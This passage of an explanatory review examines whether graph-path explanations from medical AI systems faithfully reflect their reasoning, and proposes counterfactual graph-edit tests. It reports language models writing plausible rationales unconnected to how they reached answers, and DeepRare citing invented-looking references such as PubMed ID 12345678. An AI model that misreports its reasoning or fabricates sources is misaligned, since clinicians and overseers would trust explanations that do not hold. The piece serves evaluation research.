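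Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that the explanations "accurately reflect TxGNN's internal reasoning". For the paths on the screen, this doesn't follow.

The first problem is scale. The selected 14.9% of the graph's 8,063,026 edges comes to about 1.2 million. (The total is roughly twice the number of relations in PrimeKG, probably because it counts each relation once in each direction, so the selected edges may represent some 600,000 distinct facts.) The test established that these edges together can replace the whole graph, but a clinician sees only a few of them. The amyl nitrite path has four edges, and deleting them might not change the drug's rank.

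AUPRC also summarises many predictions. It depends only on the order of correct and incorrect pairs, so it doesn't change if two correct drugs swap places. A subgraph could leave AUPRC unchanged and still change the result for the one disease a clinician asked about.

In the formula that Huang and colleagues give, the classifier calculates an edge's importance from the messages of the two nodes it joins, without reference to the drug and disease in the query. The edge between AVPR2 and heart failure would therefore have the same importance whether the user asked about amyl nitrite for NSIAD or a cream for eczema. The original GraphMask had a separate graph for each example, so its scores could vary between examples, but TxGNN uses one graph for all queries. TxGNN's scores describe which edges matter to the model in general, and the display then shows those that link the drug to the disease.

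Huang and colleagues considered several designs and chose to display paths because these improved clinicians' comprehension and satisfaction. That is a sensible reason for the design, but the choice gives little information about the model. The display omits any edge that lies on no route between drug and disease, even if that edge strongly affected the score.

Huang and colleagues also checked the paths for three rare diseases against the medical literature and found them consistent with it. This consistency supports the paths' plausibility, but showing that they are faithful would require applying the necessity test described earlier to one displayed path and one prediction.

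### How reliable are graph explainers?

Insertion and deletion tests are a finer version of the same experiment. An insertion test checks sufficiency by keeping only the top K% of edges by importance and measuring how well the model performs. A deletion test checks necessity by removing those edges instead. Repeating each test for several values of K gives a curve, and a good explainer's curve rises quickly under insertion and falls quickly under deletion. Huang and colleagues ran both tests on TxGNN and report that the top-ranked edges were crucial in each, but they again measured overall performance.

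More recent research suggests caution with such scores. *Removing* an edge can mean deleting it, setting its message to zero or replacing the message with something neutral, and *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) cites several studies in which the choice changed the score. It also notes that many explainers alter the graph while they build the explanation, so they already use one kind of removal before the evaluator picks another. GraphMask, for example, learns with stand-in messages, so an evaluator who then deletes the edges outright is testing something slightly different.

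The effect can be large. *NICE* (2026) compared masking edges to corrupting them with noise on artificial tasks where the correct explanation is known. On a counting task, masking degraded the prediction by 0.57 on a normalised scale under the correct explanation and by 0.59 under a random one, so it barely distinguished the two. With noise, the figures were 0.02 and 0.04. Masking separated them better on a second task, at 0.36 and 0.48. Part of the drop in a score after a deletion may therefore come from giving the network a graph unlike any in its training data.

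*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark of graph explainers, counts how many elements someone has to alter before the prediction changes. It stops at 100 because, it argues, nobody can meaningfully inspect a longer explanation. By that standard, 1.2 million edges can't serve as an explanation for a human reader, however well they score. Integrated Gradients and a related method needed the fewest alterations. GNNExplainer and GraphMask were the only explainers whose results varied between runs. The paper attributes their weaker results to random perturbations and a lack of access to the model's internals. The second reason is odd for GraphMask, whose classifier takes the model's own messages as input.

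Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found their explainer the most stable of the four they tried. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because researchers use "stability" to mean several things. Huang and colleagues changed the graph at random and correlated the edge scores before and after. Scores for eight million edges can correlate highly even if the path shown first changes. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) measures how much the fidelity score varies with the size of the explanation. A clinician would probably care more about whether retraining the explainer changes the path it gives for the same question.

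Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested GraphMask's consistency by training it from five random starting points. On a question-answering model, the runs agreed with a kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They call this high agreement, which it is for a study of overall patterns, but it looks worse for a single path. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, so a kappa of 0.65 implies that an edge kept in one run had about a 74% chance of being kept in another. If each edge were kept independently of the others, a three-edge path would survive a rerun intact only 41% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the edges probably aren't independent and a medical graph may behave differently. Path stability would be easy to measure for TxGNN by retraining the explainer a few times and counting how often the top path changes.

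A good score on either fidelity or stability doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. *MPGE* (2026), which explains predictions about molecules, cites evidence that faithful explanations can be unstable and that standard metrics can miss degenerate explanations. It therefore reports success, size, stability and running time separately.

### BioPathNet adds up many paths

One response to these problems is to build the prediction from paths in the first place. Hu, Oleshko and colleagues do this in *Enhancing link prediction in biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet* (*Nature Biomedical Engineering*, accepted December 2025). Their network, BioPathNet, represents the connection between two nodes instead of each node separately. On TxGNN's data, it ranked treatments better than TxGNN in all five disease areas they tested, by 5.9 to 22.6 percentage points of AUPRC. TxGNN did better on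 contraindications in three of the five.

BioPathNet puts a learned list of numbers for the question ("which drugs treat this?") on the disease node and zeros everywhere else. In each layer, every node multiplies its neighbours' lists by learned numbers for the connecting relation and adds up the results. After four layers, the list on a drug node combines all the routes of up to four hops from the disease to that drug. A final network turns that list into a probability. If no such route exists, no signal from the disease reaches the drug, unlike in TxGNN.

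BioPathNet displays the ten most important paths, and a simplified version with one number per edge shows how much this can leave out. In that version, the score is calculated by multiplying the numbers along each path and adding the results. If one path contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, a second contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and a hundred weak ones contribute 0.02 each, the total is 2.76. The ten displayed paths would account for 0.92, or a third of the total. The clinician would see two convincing routes and eight minor ones, but not the 92 paths that contributed the other two thirds. The display doesn't report the share that its ten paths account for, and in the real model that share is hard to define because each layer also applies a nonlinear step.

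The ranking of the paths is also an approximation. In principle, a path's importance is the rate at which the prediction changes when the path's contribution changes slightly. There are too many paths to calculate this for each one, so Hu and colleagues calculate an importance for each edge and add these up along the path. This can favour long paths. A path of four edges with an importance of 0.25 each ranks above a path of two edges with 0.5 and 0.4, although each edge in the shorter path matters more. The effect of a small change also doesn't show what would happen if the path were removed, especially since accuracy on drug indications fell only after Hu and colleagues randomly deleted at least half of the background edges.

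Bosutinib was one of BioPathNet's top suggestions for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia among drugs the graph didn't already list as treatments, with a probability of 0.721. The leading path from the disease to the drug runs through genes linked to the disease, two related leukaemias and the gene BCR. This path makes medical sense, since bosutinib is approved for one of those related leukaemias and researchers are investigating it for acute lymphoblastic leukaemia. But the learned numbers that rank this path above the others are as opaque as TxGNN's.

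In the explanations for BioPathNet's top predictions, other drugs and diseases appeared more often than genes and symptoms. The model seems to predict largely by analogy with diseases that already have treatments, much as TxGNN does when it borrows from similar diseases, but BioPathNet's paths make the analogy visible. Hu and colleagues suggest that future versions might block messages along treatment edges to bring out molecular mechanisms. That would change how the model predicts as well as its explanations, and might make it less accurate.

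Their main check on the explanations was whether the genes in the top paths have known links to the disease, and many do. In *GraphIX*, Takagi, Kamada and colleagues (2022) ran a similar check on an earlier model. They tested whether the protein with the highest contribution was the drug's known target in 21 cancer cases. The target ranked fourth out of 38 candidates for sorafenib in acute myeloid leukaemia, and first for several drugs in chronic myelogenous leukaemia. Both checks test plausibility, and the second is fairly easy to pass because the graph included known drug targets and Takagi and colleagues kept only cases where the target was directly connected to the drug or the disease.

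### REx walks the graph

Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025), in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*, take a different approach with REx. They train an agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, to walk through the graph from a drug. At each node the agent either follows an edge or stops. It can't see which disease it should reach, only where it is and where it started. At the end of the walk it receives

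reward = fidelity × relevance

Fidelity is 1 if the walk ends at the right disease and 0 if it doesn't. Relevance measures how specific the nodes on the path are. The information content of a node is −log(its number of edges ÷ number of triples in the graph). In a graph of a million triples, a node with 10,000 edges scores 4.6 and a node with 10 edges scores 11.5. An edge's score is the average of its two nodes' scores, and a path's score is the average of its edges' scores.

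Relevance is meant to discourage paths that are true but explain very little. Nunes and colleagues give this example: sunitinib is an anticancer drug, anticancer drugs treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. A path through a specific gene would receive a higher reward. But a node can also have few edges because few people have studied it, so the reward may favour obscure facts over important ones. Nunes and colleagues reduce this bias by grouping similar concepts before counting edges.

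AIhub's *Rewarding explainability in drug repurposing with knowledge graphs* (2025), a summary by two of the researchers, calls a path faithful when it connects the drug to the disease. This "fidelity" is not faithfulness as this field usually defines it, because any connecting path qualifies, including one that had no influence on the recommendation.

Whether a REx path explains a recommendation therefore depends on where the recommendation came from. If the prediction is the disease the agent reached, the path is the route it took. But Nunes and colleagues also present REx as a way to validate hypotheses from other AI systems. A path that REx finds for one of TxGNN's suggestions may be a good scientific argument for trying the drug, but it doesn't explain why TxGNN suggested it.

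Even when the agent made the prediction, the path shows which edges it followed but not why it chose them. At each step, a neural network with a memory of the path so far assigns a probability to every available edge, and the reasons for those probabilities lie in its learned weights. The reward shows what kind of path training encouraged, which is more information than most models provide, but it doesn't explain why the agent chose one gene over another. A display could at least list the most probable edges the agent did not take, with their probabilities.

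REx also edits the agent's paths before presenting them as an explanation. It groups them by pattern, such as drug-gene-disease, and from each group keeps the path with the highest information content, which may not be the one the agent was most likely to take. It then merges the selected paths and adds broader categories from medical vocabularies for context. The final diagram therefore includes some edges the agent never followed, so a reader who wants the agent's actual route also needs the original paths.

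## Paths supplied to or written by a language model

A language model can answer a medical question from the facts in its prompt or from what it learned in training, and the answer reads the same either way. Some systems search a graph and put the paths they find into the prompt, while others have the model write its own path.

### One query through DR.KNOWS

Gao's system, DR.KNOWS, tries to predict the diagnoses that a hospital doctor lists in the plan section of a daily progress note. It reads two other sections, the patient's report and the doctor's assessment. It leaves out the fourth section, which contains measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory results, partly because T5, one of the language models in the study, could take in only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). An eGFR of 28 would therefore reach the model only if the doctor had repeated it in one of the two sections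 it reads.

A concept extractor first matches phrases in a patient's note to standard medical concepts. In one case from Gao's error analysis, the note stated that the patient had no known drug allergies, but the extracted concepts included "drug allergy". They also included "consulting with", a procedure.

DR.KNOWS then looks up each concept's neighbours in a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies from the US National Library of Medicine. A physician chose the 107 relation types, out of 270, that were most useful for diagnosis, such as "causative agent of". A graph neural network scores each candidate path against the note and the list of concepts, keeps the few with the highest scores, and extends those by another hop. The network was trained to score paths higher when they end at a recorded diagnosis, so its ranking is already, in part,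 a prediction of the diagnosis.

Finally, the system assembles a prompt. It tells the language model to imagine being a medical professional with a knowledge graph, and supplies the note and the best paths, with arrows between the concepts. It asks for three diagnoses and then for the reasoning. In this case the paths included:

- "consulting with" to "consultation-action", which is no help with a diagnosis;
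- "drug allergy" to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine, which contradicts the note;
- a path about cirrhosis of the liver, which was a correct diagnosis.

ChatGPT left cirrhosis out of its answer.

| Step | What a log can hold | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Note | the exact text | nothing hidden |
| Concept extraction | the list of concepts | which concepts the extractor missed |
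| Candidate paths | every edge the system looked up | nothing hidden |
| Ranking | each path's score | why the network gave that score |
| Prompt | the exact text, with the paths | nothing hidden |
| Diagnosis | the model's answer | how the model used the note and the paths |
| Reasoning | the text the model wrote | whether the text describes how the model got its answer |

The last two steps happen inside the language model. The earlier steps run in separate software, so a hospital could log them and an auditor could rerun them. But the auditor could tell from the log only that the cirrhosis path was in the prompt, not why ChatGPT didn't use it.

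### Did the paths improve the diagnoses?

Gao's team tested the models on intensive-care notes, with and without paths. The scores below are F-scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall. A diagnosis counts as correct if it appears in the plan.

| Model | Without paths | With paths |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| Flan-T5, trained to follow instructions | 25.3 | 27.4 |
| Clinical-T5, trained on hospital notes | 19.6 | 23.2 |
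| ChatGPT, no worked examples in the prompt | 16.0 | 18.2 |
| ChatGPT, three examples | 21.0 | 25.3 |
| ChatGPT, five examples | 21.0 | 26.0 |

The score rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points in all six comparisons, which is reasonable evidence that the paths as a group affected the answers. Some of the gain may have come from the prompt's wording, because only the prompt with paths mentioned a knowledge graph. Experiments that remove or replace the graph facts test the paths' effect more directly.

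The scores are low in absolute terms. At best, only about a quarter of ChatGPT's diagnoses matched the plan. Most of the paths also led to the wrong concepts, as only 19% of those that the best version of the ranker picked on these notes were recorded diagnoses. "ChatGPT" here means GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is far weaker than current models. A stronger model might gain less from the paths because it can already recall more of the facts in them.

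Two medical professionals then rated the reasoning that ChatGPT wrote for 92 notes, with and without paths. The evaluation left out T5, which had the best score in the table, because it didn't produce a usable reasoning section. The raters judged ChatGPT's reasoning correct for 51 notes with paths and 46 without. Gao reports P < 0.001, which can't come from those counts alone. Even if the paths had made five rationales correct and none incorrect, a paired test would give a P of about 0.06. The raters used a five-point scale, so the test presumably compared the full ratings. ChatGPT failed to support a diagnosis in 15 notes with paths and 9 without, but that difference may be due to chance (P = 0.16).

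The raters saw only the note, the recorded diagnoses and ChatGPT's output, so their ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The prompt asks for the diagnoses before the reasoning. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. If ChatGPT answered in the order requested, the written reasoning could not have influenced the diagnoses.

### Retrieval logs, citations and written rationales

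Take the patient with an eGFR of 28 again. Suppose that a system like DR.KNOWS does receive this number, puts all five metformin triples into the prompt, and the language model correctly advises against metformin. The screen has a panel called "reasoning path". Depending on the designer, the panel could contain any of the following:

| Panel content | In this case | When it is accurate | How the answer could still come from something else |
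|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval log | the five triples | those triples were in the prompt | the model ignored them and relied on its training |
| Citations | "contraindicated in severe kidney impairment", with a link to the label | the label supports the statement | the model already knew the rule and attached the label to it |
| Written rationale | "The eGFR is below 30, the kidneys clear metformin, and the drug could build up and cause lactic acidosis" | every step is true | the model learned that metformin and low eGFR don't go together, and wrote a textbook argument for it |

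All three can be accurate at once while the answer comes entirely from the model's training. This is quite likely for metformin, because the kidney warning appears in many documents that a language model could have learned from. This patient gets the right advice anyway. But if the rule changed, a hospital might update the edge in its graph and see the new fact in every log while the model went on giving the old advice.

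A retrieval log has an advantage over citations and rationales because the language model doesn't write it. The log also shows the most that the graph can have contributed. If the answer depends on a fact that is in neither the patient's record nor the log, the model must have learned that fact in training or made it up. A clinician can check a citation by reading the source. A rationale is harder to check because, although a clinician can compare its medical claims with a textbook, no document records what the model computed. Finding out whether the rationale affects the answer requires changing something and running the system again.

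### Rationales learned from another model

Training a model on good examples is one way to get better rationales. *RES-MR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that recommends sets of drugs for hospital patients. The system retrieves facts from PrimeKG by collecting the direct neighbours of the patient's diagnoses and procedures, and by searching for the graph entries closest in meaning to the clinical note.

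GPT-5 wrote the explanations used for training. For each hospital visit, it received the patient's details, the retrieved facts and the drugs the doctors had prescribed, then explained step by step how the patient's condition connected to those drugs. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters learned to write this kind of explanation, followed by a drug list.

GPT-5 was therefore justifying a prescription that a doctor had already written. The doctor may have chosen a drug because the patient had tolerated it before, or because the hospital stocked it, and GPT-5 would still have supplied a pharmacological reason. The smaller model then learned to write similar arguments. Unlike ChatGPT in the DR.KNOWS study, it writes its rationale before the drugs, so the rationale can influence the drug list, but nothing in this training checks that it does.

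A second stage of training weakens the connection further. The model generates several outputs for each patient, and each output receives

reward = (1 − ρ) × benefit − ρ × harm

where ρ is the weight on safety. Benefit measures how far the drugs overlap with the real prescription and how closely they resemble drugs that the graph lists as treatments for the patient's conditions. Harm counts interactions between the drugs, and adds a penalty for drugs that look riskier than the patient's personal limit. Every term depends on the drugs alone. Two outputs with the same drugs would get the same reward even if one rationale was sound and the other was nonsense, as long as both kept to the required format.

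The personal limit is based on the drugs the patient has taken before. A patient with a history of risky prescriptions gets a looser limit, on the assumption that their doctors had judged the risk acceptable. A clinician would want to know this, but GPT-5 wrote its explanations without being given the limit. The model therefore learned to explain its choices before it learned the limit, which helps determine them.

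Wang and colleagues evaluate the rationales with BLEURT, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference explanation. Their system scored 0.45 on one hospital dataset, compared with 0.41 and 0.38 for two rivals. But a model can score well by sounding like the reference, which is the problem Jacovi and Goldberg identified with expert-written explanations. On the same dataset, only 28% of all the drugs listed by the model or the doctor were on both lists. The doctor's list isn't the only acceptable one, but the model writes a rationale for every choice it makes, including the bad ones.

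Wang and colleagues call the explanations "verifiable", but a doctor can verify only the medical statements in them.

### Comparing a stated path with a reference path

In *VeriLLMed*, Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026) check stated paths on a larger scale. Their tool is for developers who want to find out why a medical language model makes mistakes but may lack the medical knowledge to judge its reasoning. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini 530 diagnostic questions from medical licensing exams, and it returned an answer and a path of medical concepts for each.

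The tool matches the concepts in the model's path to entries in a biomedical graph. It then builds a reference path by finding the shortest routes through the graph from the symptoms and diseases in the question to the correct answer. A language model discards routes that don't fit the case. Comparing the two paths can reveal three kinds of error:

- **Missing error:** the model's path leaves out a concept from the reference path that connects to the correct answer but not to the model's answer.
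- **Relation error:** the path steps from one concept to another when no route in the graph connects them.
- **Branch error:** the path steps from a concept that connects to the correct answer to one that doesn't.

In one case study, a developer found that fever was often missing from the model's paths, and that the model tended to diagnose infections when the right answer was an inflammatory disease. The developer added examples of non-infectious diseases to the prompt. The model then got all eight affected questions right, and overall accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.3%.

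This result is useful to the developer and suggests that the errors in the paths were related to the errors in the answers. It's weaker evidence that the paths describe how the model reasons. If the accuracy figures cover all 530 questions, the gain was about 15 questions, and nearly half of it came from outside the pattern the developer had found. The new examples may simply have made the model less likely to diagnose infections. The developer also measured the improvement on the same questions that had revealed the problem.

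Fever counts as missing only if the graph has no route from fever to the model's wrong answer. Most of those wrong answers were infections, which commonly cause fever. In the second case study, the tool flagged steps from itching to skin disorders as relation errors, which would mean that the graph had no route between them. Some of these apparent errors may be gaps in the graph. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or outdated relations can affect the results, and that the graph may lack valid alternative routes to a diagnosis.

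Even with a perfect graph, the comparison would only show whether a stated path is medically sound. The reference path is a route to the correct answer, built by software that already had that answer, and it contains no information about GPT-5-mini. A model could recognise a disease from a familiar exam question and then write a path that matches the reference exactly. Xiang and colleagues ask for structured paths partly because free-form explanations can be unfaithful. Structured paths are easier to compare, but the model still writes them, so they can be unfaithful too.

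### What the physicians scored in DeepRare

*An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which diagnoses rare diseases and cites its sources. Its central language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, draws on web searches, medical literature, rare-disease databases, older diagnostic programs and a bank of 67,795 past cases, so it isn't purely a graph reasoner. The trace is a written rationale with numbered references, not a chain of triples that a reader could replay.

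DeepRare first converts the patient's symptoms to standard terms, then gathers evidence and drafts a list of diagnoses. In a step called self-reflection, it looks up each disease on the list and judges whether the diagnosis is correct. If it rejects them all, it starts again with a wider search. Once it accepts at least one, it writes the final top five diagnoses with reasons and references.

DeepRare ranked the right disease first in an average of 57% of cases across seven public datasets, compared with 33% for the next best method. On 163 hospital cases, it did so 64% of the time, compared with an average of 55% for five experienced physicians who could use search engines but not AI.

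The version of *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* in *Nature* (2026) reports in its abstract that expert review "achieved 95.4% agreement on its reasoning chains". According to the full paper, this figure is the average score physicians gave the references DeepRare cited, not a measure of whether they agreed with each step of its reasoning. Ten physicians specialising in rare diseases reviewed 180 cases, three per case. They saw the patient's information, DeepRare's diagnoses and the list of references, and scored each reference as accurate if it was reliable and directly relevant to the model's final diagnosis.

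The figure is therefore a rating of the references. It doesn't measure how often the physicians agreed with each other, and they didn't score the steps from the evidence to the diagnosis. A good article on Marfan syndrome is a reliable and relevant reference for that diagnosis even if the model didn't use it or the patient doesn't have the syndrome. If the 180 cases were typical, DeepRare ranked the wrong disease first in a large share of them, yet the physicians approved nearly all the references.

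Zhao and colleagues sort the rejected references into two groups but don't give numbers for either. Some were invented web addresses that looked plausible but led nowhere. Others were irrelevant, which they attribute to wrong diagnoses that led the model to cite sources "unrelated to the true disease". Relevance to the true disease is a different standard from relevance to the model's own diagnosis, and the physicians may not all have applied the same one.

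DeepRare tests every link before it displays the answer, to remove invented references. A link passes if its address has a valid form and the server responds with a page or a redirect. The test doesn't check what the page is about.

Two of the paper's failure cases show what kinds of references can pass the test. In one, the patient had bone problems and a low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which together point to hypophosphatasia, a metabolic bone disease. DeepRare gave more weight to an antibody result and diagnosed an autoimmune disease. It cited a declaration on population policy, two papers on head and neck cancer and a study of castration and oestrogen therapy. Their PubMed identifiers included 12345678 and 23456789, which look made up. If such a number happens to belong to a real paper, its link will open and pass the test.

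The other patient was a newborn who died with high levels of ammonia in the blood. The cause was CPS1 deficiency, but DeepRare's first choice was OTC deficiency, a closely related disorder. The mistake is understandable, because doctors can often tell the two apart only with a urine test, which wasn't in the record. But the references for OTC deficiency were weak. One of the three was a language model's own earlier guess that the patient had it. Another was a similar past case, but that patient had propionic acidaemia. The rationale also cites sources numbered up to 15, although the printed list ends at 11.

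The references also omit steps that affected the result. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini by default, summarises each web page or article for the central model, so a reference may point to a long article when the central model received only a one-paragraph summary. The instructions for the final answer forbid listing the self-reflection step as a source, although its verdicts are part of the input and can eliminate a disease. The references therefore won't show a clinician why a disease is missing from the top five. A full log would include the summaries and the verdicts.

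Three specialists also classified 200 cases in which the right disease wasn't in the top five.

| Main problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave the wrong weight to the findings | 82 |
| Chose a disease that looks almost the same | 77 |
| Chose a related disease with a similar underlying process | 31 |
| Got a fact wrong in the reasoning | 5 |
| Linked the evidence wrongly | 5 |

Only ten of the 200 failures came mainly from false facts or misused evidence. In the largest group, the logic was sound but DeepRare gave too much weight to some findings and too little to others. Checking the references would rarely have caught these mistakes, because a reference list doesn't show how much weight DeepRare gave each finding.

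Zhao and colleagues' tests with parts of DeepRare switched off show more about where its answers come from. On 40 cases from published papers, the language model GPT-4o ranked the right disease first 2.5% of the time by itself and 62.5% of the time when it could also search the bank of past cases. On 88 cases from a German clinic, the figure was 47.7% with or without the search. The case bank held patients very similar to those in the first dataset but few like those in the second. A reference to "a similar case" may therefore be the main reason for one diagnosis and have no effect on another, though the two references would look the same on the screen.

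## Testing whether a recommendation depends on its path

Some of DeepRare's diagnoses depended on its references to past cases and others did not, but the difference appeared only when Zhao and colleagues switched off the case search. The same approach works for a single graph path. An evaluator changes the graph, runs the same patient through the system again, and checks whether the recommendation changes. This tests the effect of one path on one recommendation, whereas TxGNN's fidelity test removed millions of edges and measured average accuracy.

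### Corrupted graphs that kept their accuracy

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, gave an early warning that models might not use graph paths as people assume. They studied question-answering models that combine a text reader with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as "child, at location, classroom". They trained each model on the real graph, then altered every edge and measured accuracy again without retraining. If a model reasons over the facts as a person would, its accuracy should fall. The table shows one model's results on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

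| Graph supplied | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.8% | 56.9% |
| Relations swapped between edges | 67.0% | 53.4% |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Edges redirected to other concepts | 66.6% | 53.4% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 66.8% | 52.2% |
| Relations replaced by a program trained to keep accuracy high | 67.3% | 55.2% |
| No graph | 62.0% | 53.4% |

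On OpenBookQA, none of the changes to the graph affected accuracy much. The most thorough corruption raised it slightly, from 66.8% to 67.3%. The model without a graph scored only 62.0%, so including a graph seemed to add about five points even when its facts were nonsense.

The comparison is probably part of the explanation. The study reports the same no-graph score for both graph models, so that score seems to come from a separate text-only model. When Raman and colleagues kept the trained graph model and replaced its graph signal with zeros, it scored 64.8%. By that measure, the graph added two points, and the other 2.8 came from something else about the model. A no-graph test should therefore use the same system with the graph emptied.

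On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simple corruptions eliminated the graph's benefit, so the content of the facts did matter. Only the trained program preserved some of the benefit, about half. Its training rewarded it for keeping the answers accurate while it chose from relations that looked as wrong as possible. This shows that a graph can look absurd to people and still help the model, but not that the model is robust to ordinary errors.

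Three people also rated the paths that one of the models weighted most heavily on questions it had answered correctly. With the original graph, the paths averaged about 0.36 out of 1 for making sense and 0.1 for relevance. The raters agreed only slightly, so these figures are rough. Still, the model answered correctly while giving the most weight to paths that meant little to human readers.

These are old models with small text readers, while current systems usually put the facts into a language model's prompt. The experiment is still worth copying, with more comparisons and applied to one case at a time.

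### Five versions of the graph

In the metformin example, the displayed path depends on a single edge, "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes". A tester can run the system for each patient with five versions of the graph.

| Version | Change in the metformin example | What it helps find out |
|---|---|---|
| Full graph | none | the recommendation to be explained |
| Path removed | delete "metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes" | whether the system needs this path |
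| False replacement | delete that edge and add "levothyroxine, treats, type 2 diabetes" | whether the system follows what the path states |
| Unrelated graph | supply facts about asthma instead | whether the system needs relevant facts |
| No graph | supply no facts | what the system does from the patient's record and its training |

Levothyroxine is a thyroid hormone and doesn't treat diabetes. The false edge should name a particular wrong answer like this one, because then the tester can count how often the system gives exactly that answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) calls this a "flip-to-target" criterion. If the system switches to some other drug, the edit may simply have confused it. If it switches to levothyroxine, it almost certainly read the edge. (All of this has to happen offline, well away from anyone's actual treatment.)

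When runs with and without a graph are compared, everything else must stay the same, including the prompt. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) retracts a result because the prompts differed. The runs with a graph told the models to use only the facts provided. The runs without a graph omitted that instruction, which let the models answer from memory. The omission seems natural when there are no facts to provide. On questions that needed four hops, the graph appeared to lower the score by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. When both sets of runs had the same instruction, the apparent harm disappeared.

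The tester also needs to rerun the full graph with nothing changed, because a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* how misleading an edit test can be without an unedited comparison. They copied four words from a model's answer into another passage in its prompt, then checked whether the model cited that passage. In one version of the test, the model cited it 79% to 90% of the time after the edit, down from 100% before, because that version used only passages the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Without the 100% figure, the result would suggest that the copied words caused the citations.

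A further control is to delete a random set of edges of the same size, since any deletion might disrupt the system. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, did something similar with a language-model agent that explores a general-knowledge graph and cites the entities behind its answer. On 25 questions that the language model couldn't answer alone, the agent's accuracy was 76%. It fell to 36% when they removed the cited entities, but was 84% when they removed the same number of uncited ones. Even with so few questions, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only the cited entities available, the agent's accuracy was 68%.

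But random deletion can also lower a model's score. In *MissDiag* (2026), it lowered four language models' F-scores by 5 to 11 points on a 100-point scale, while deleting facts next to the answer lowered them by 13 to 21 points. Without the random control, a tester would have attributed the whole 13 to 21 points to the importance of those facts.

### One hundred invented cases

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 100 patients with type 2 diabetes. With the full graph, the system recommends metformin for all of them and displays the same path each time. The table groups the patients by the results of the other four runs.

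| Group | Patients | Path removed | False replacement | Unrelated graph | No graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | no drug | levothyroxine | no drug | no drug |
| B | 20 | metformin | metformin | no drug | no drug |
| C | 35 | metformin | metformin | metformin | metformin |
| D | 10 | metformin | levothyroxine | metformin | metformin |
| E | 5 | insulin | insulin | insulin | insulin |
| *Still metformin* | *of 100* | *65* | *55* | *45* | *45* |

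For group A, the hospital can conclude that the recommendation depended on the path. The system stops recommending metformin when the edge is removed, and when given the false edge, it recommends the drug named there.

Group B's recommendations depend on the graph but not on this path, probably because there is a second route to metformin, such as the one through liver glucose production. Suppose the hospital deletes both routes and the system then recommends no drug for 18 of the 20 patients. For those 18, either route was enough to produce the recommendation, so neither was necessary. Reporting that the displayed path had no influence would be wrong, as would presenting it as the only reason. An accurate display would show both routes.

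This is a general weakness of removing one thing at a time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) points out that a model with several independent lines of reasoning will appear not to use its stated steps even when it does. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) addresses the same problem in long documents that repeat a fact. It measures a "redundancy effect", the share of correct answers that stay correct when one copy of the fact is hidden but become wrong when all copies are hidden. If metformin counts as the correct answer for all 100 patients, the redundancy effect here is 18%.

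There is medical evidence that the problem is real. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, hid different combinations of patient findings from five language models. Reviewers judged that 11 of the combinations they examined had influenced a diagnosis in a clinically invalid way. Testing single findings would have caught none of the 11, and testing pairs would have caught four. (The 11 came from a search of combinations of up to three findings, so there may be others that only larger combinations would reveal.)

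Testing every combination of routes soon requires many tests. Ten routes from a disease to a drug make 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. A quicker method is to delete all the known routes at once and then restore only the displayed path. If the system recommends metformin again, the path is sufficient, whatever else the graph contains.

In group C, the system recommends metformin whatever the graph contains. It may have learned this in training, or the patient's record may already list metformin. Either way, the hospital has no grounds for presenting the path as the reason for the recommendation.

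Group D looks like group C until the false replacement. The system recommends metformin even without the path, but a false edge changes the recommendation, so the system does read the path. A hospital that only deleted edges would wrongly assume that errors in the graph couldn't affect the system's advice for these ten patients.

Group E is harder to interpret. The path affected the recommendation, because without it the system recommends insulin. But the system didn't follow the false edge. It may have detected that the edge was false and ignored it, or it may use the path in a way this test doesn't capture.

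The hospital could accurately summarise these results in several ways. The path was necessary for 35 patients (groups A and E). Some part of the graph was necessary for 55 (A, B and E). A false edge changed the recommended drug to levothyroxine for 40 (A and D). A supplier who wanted to make the path look important would quote the 55, although deleting the path did not change the recommendation for 20 of those patients.

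Variation between identical runs also needs to be subtracted. If rerunning the full graph unchanged alters the answer for 4 of 100 patients, the deletion accounts for about 31 of the 35 changes. Some patients will also be in the wrong group, so repeating each run several times would be better than relying on one.

Finally, removing information can greatly change a system's scores without changing its recommendation. Liao and colleagues removed a family history of myasthenia gravis from a patient's record. With one model, that diagnosis still ranked first, but its lead over the runner-up shrank greatly. With another, a smaller shift changed the diagnosis. If a system gives scores as well as recommendations, the tester should record both.

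### What survives a wrong graph

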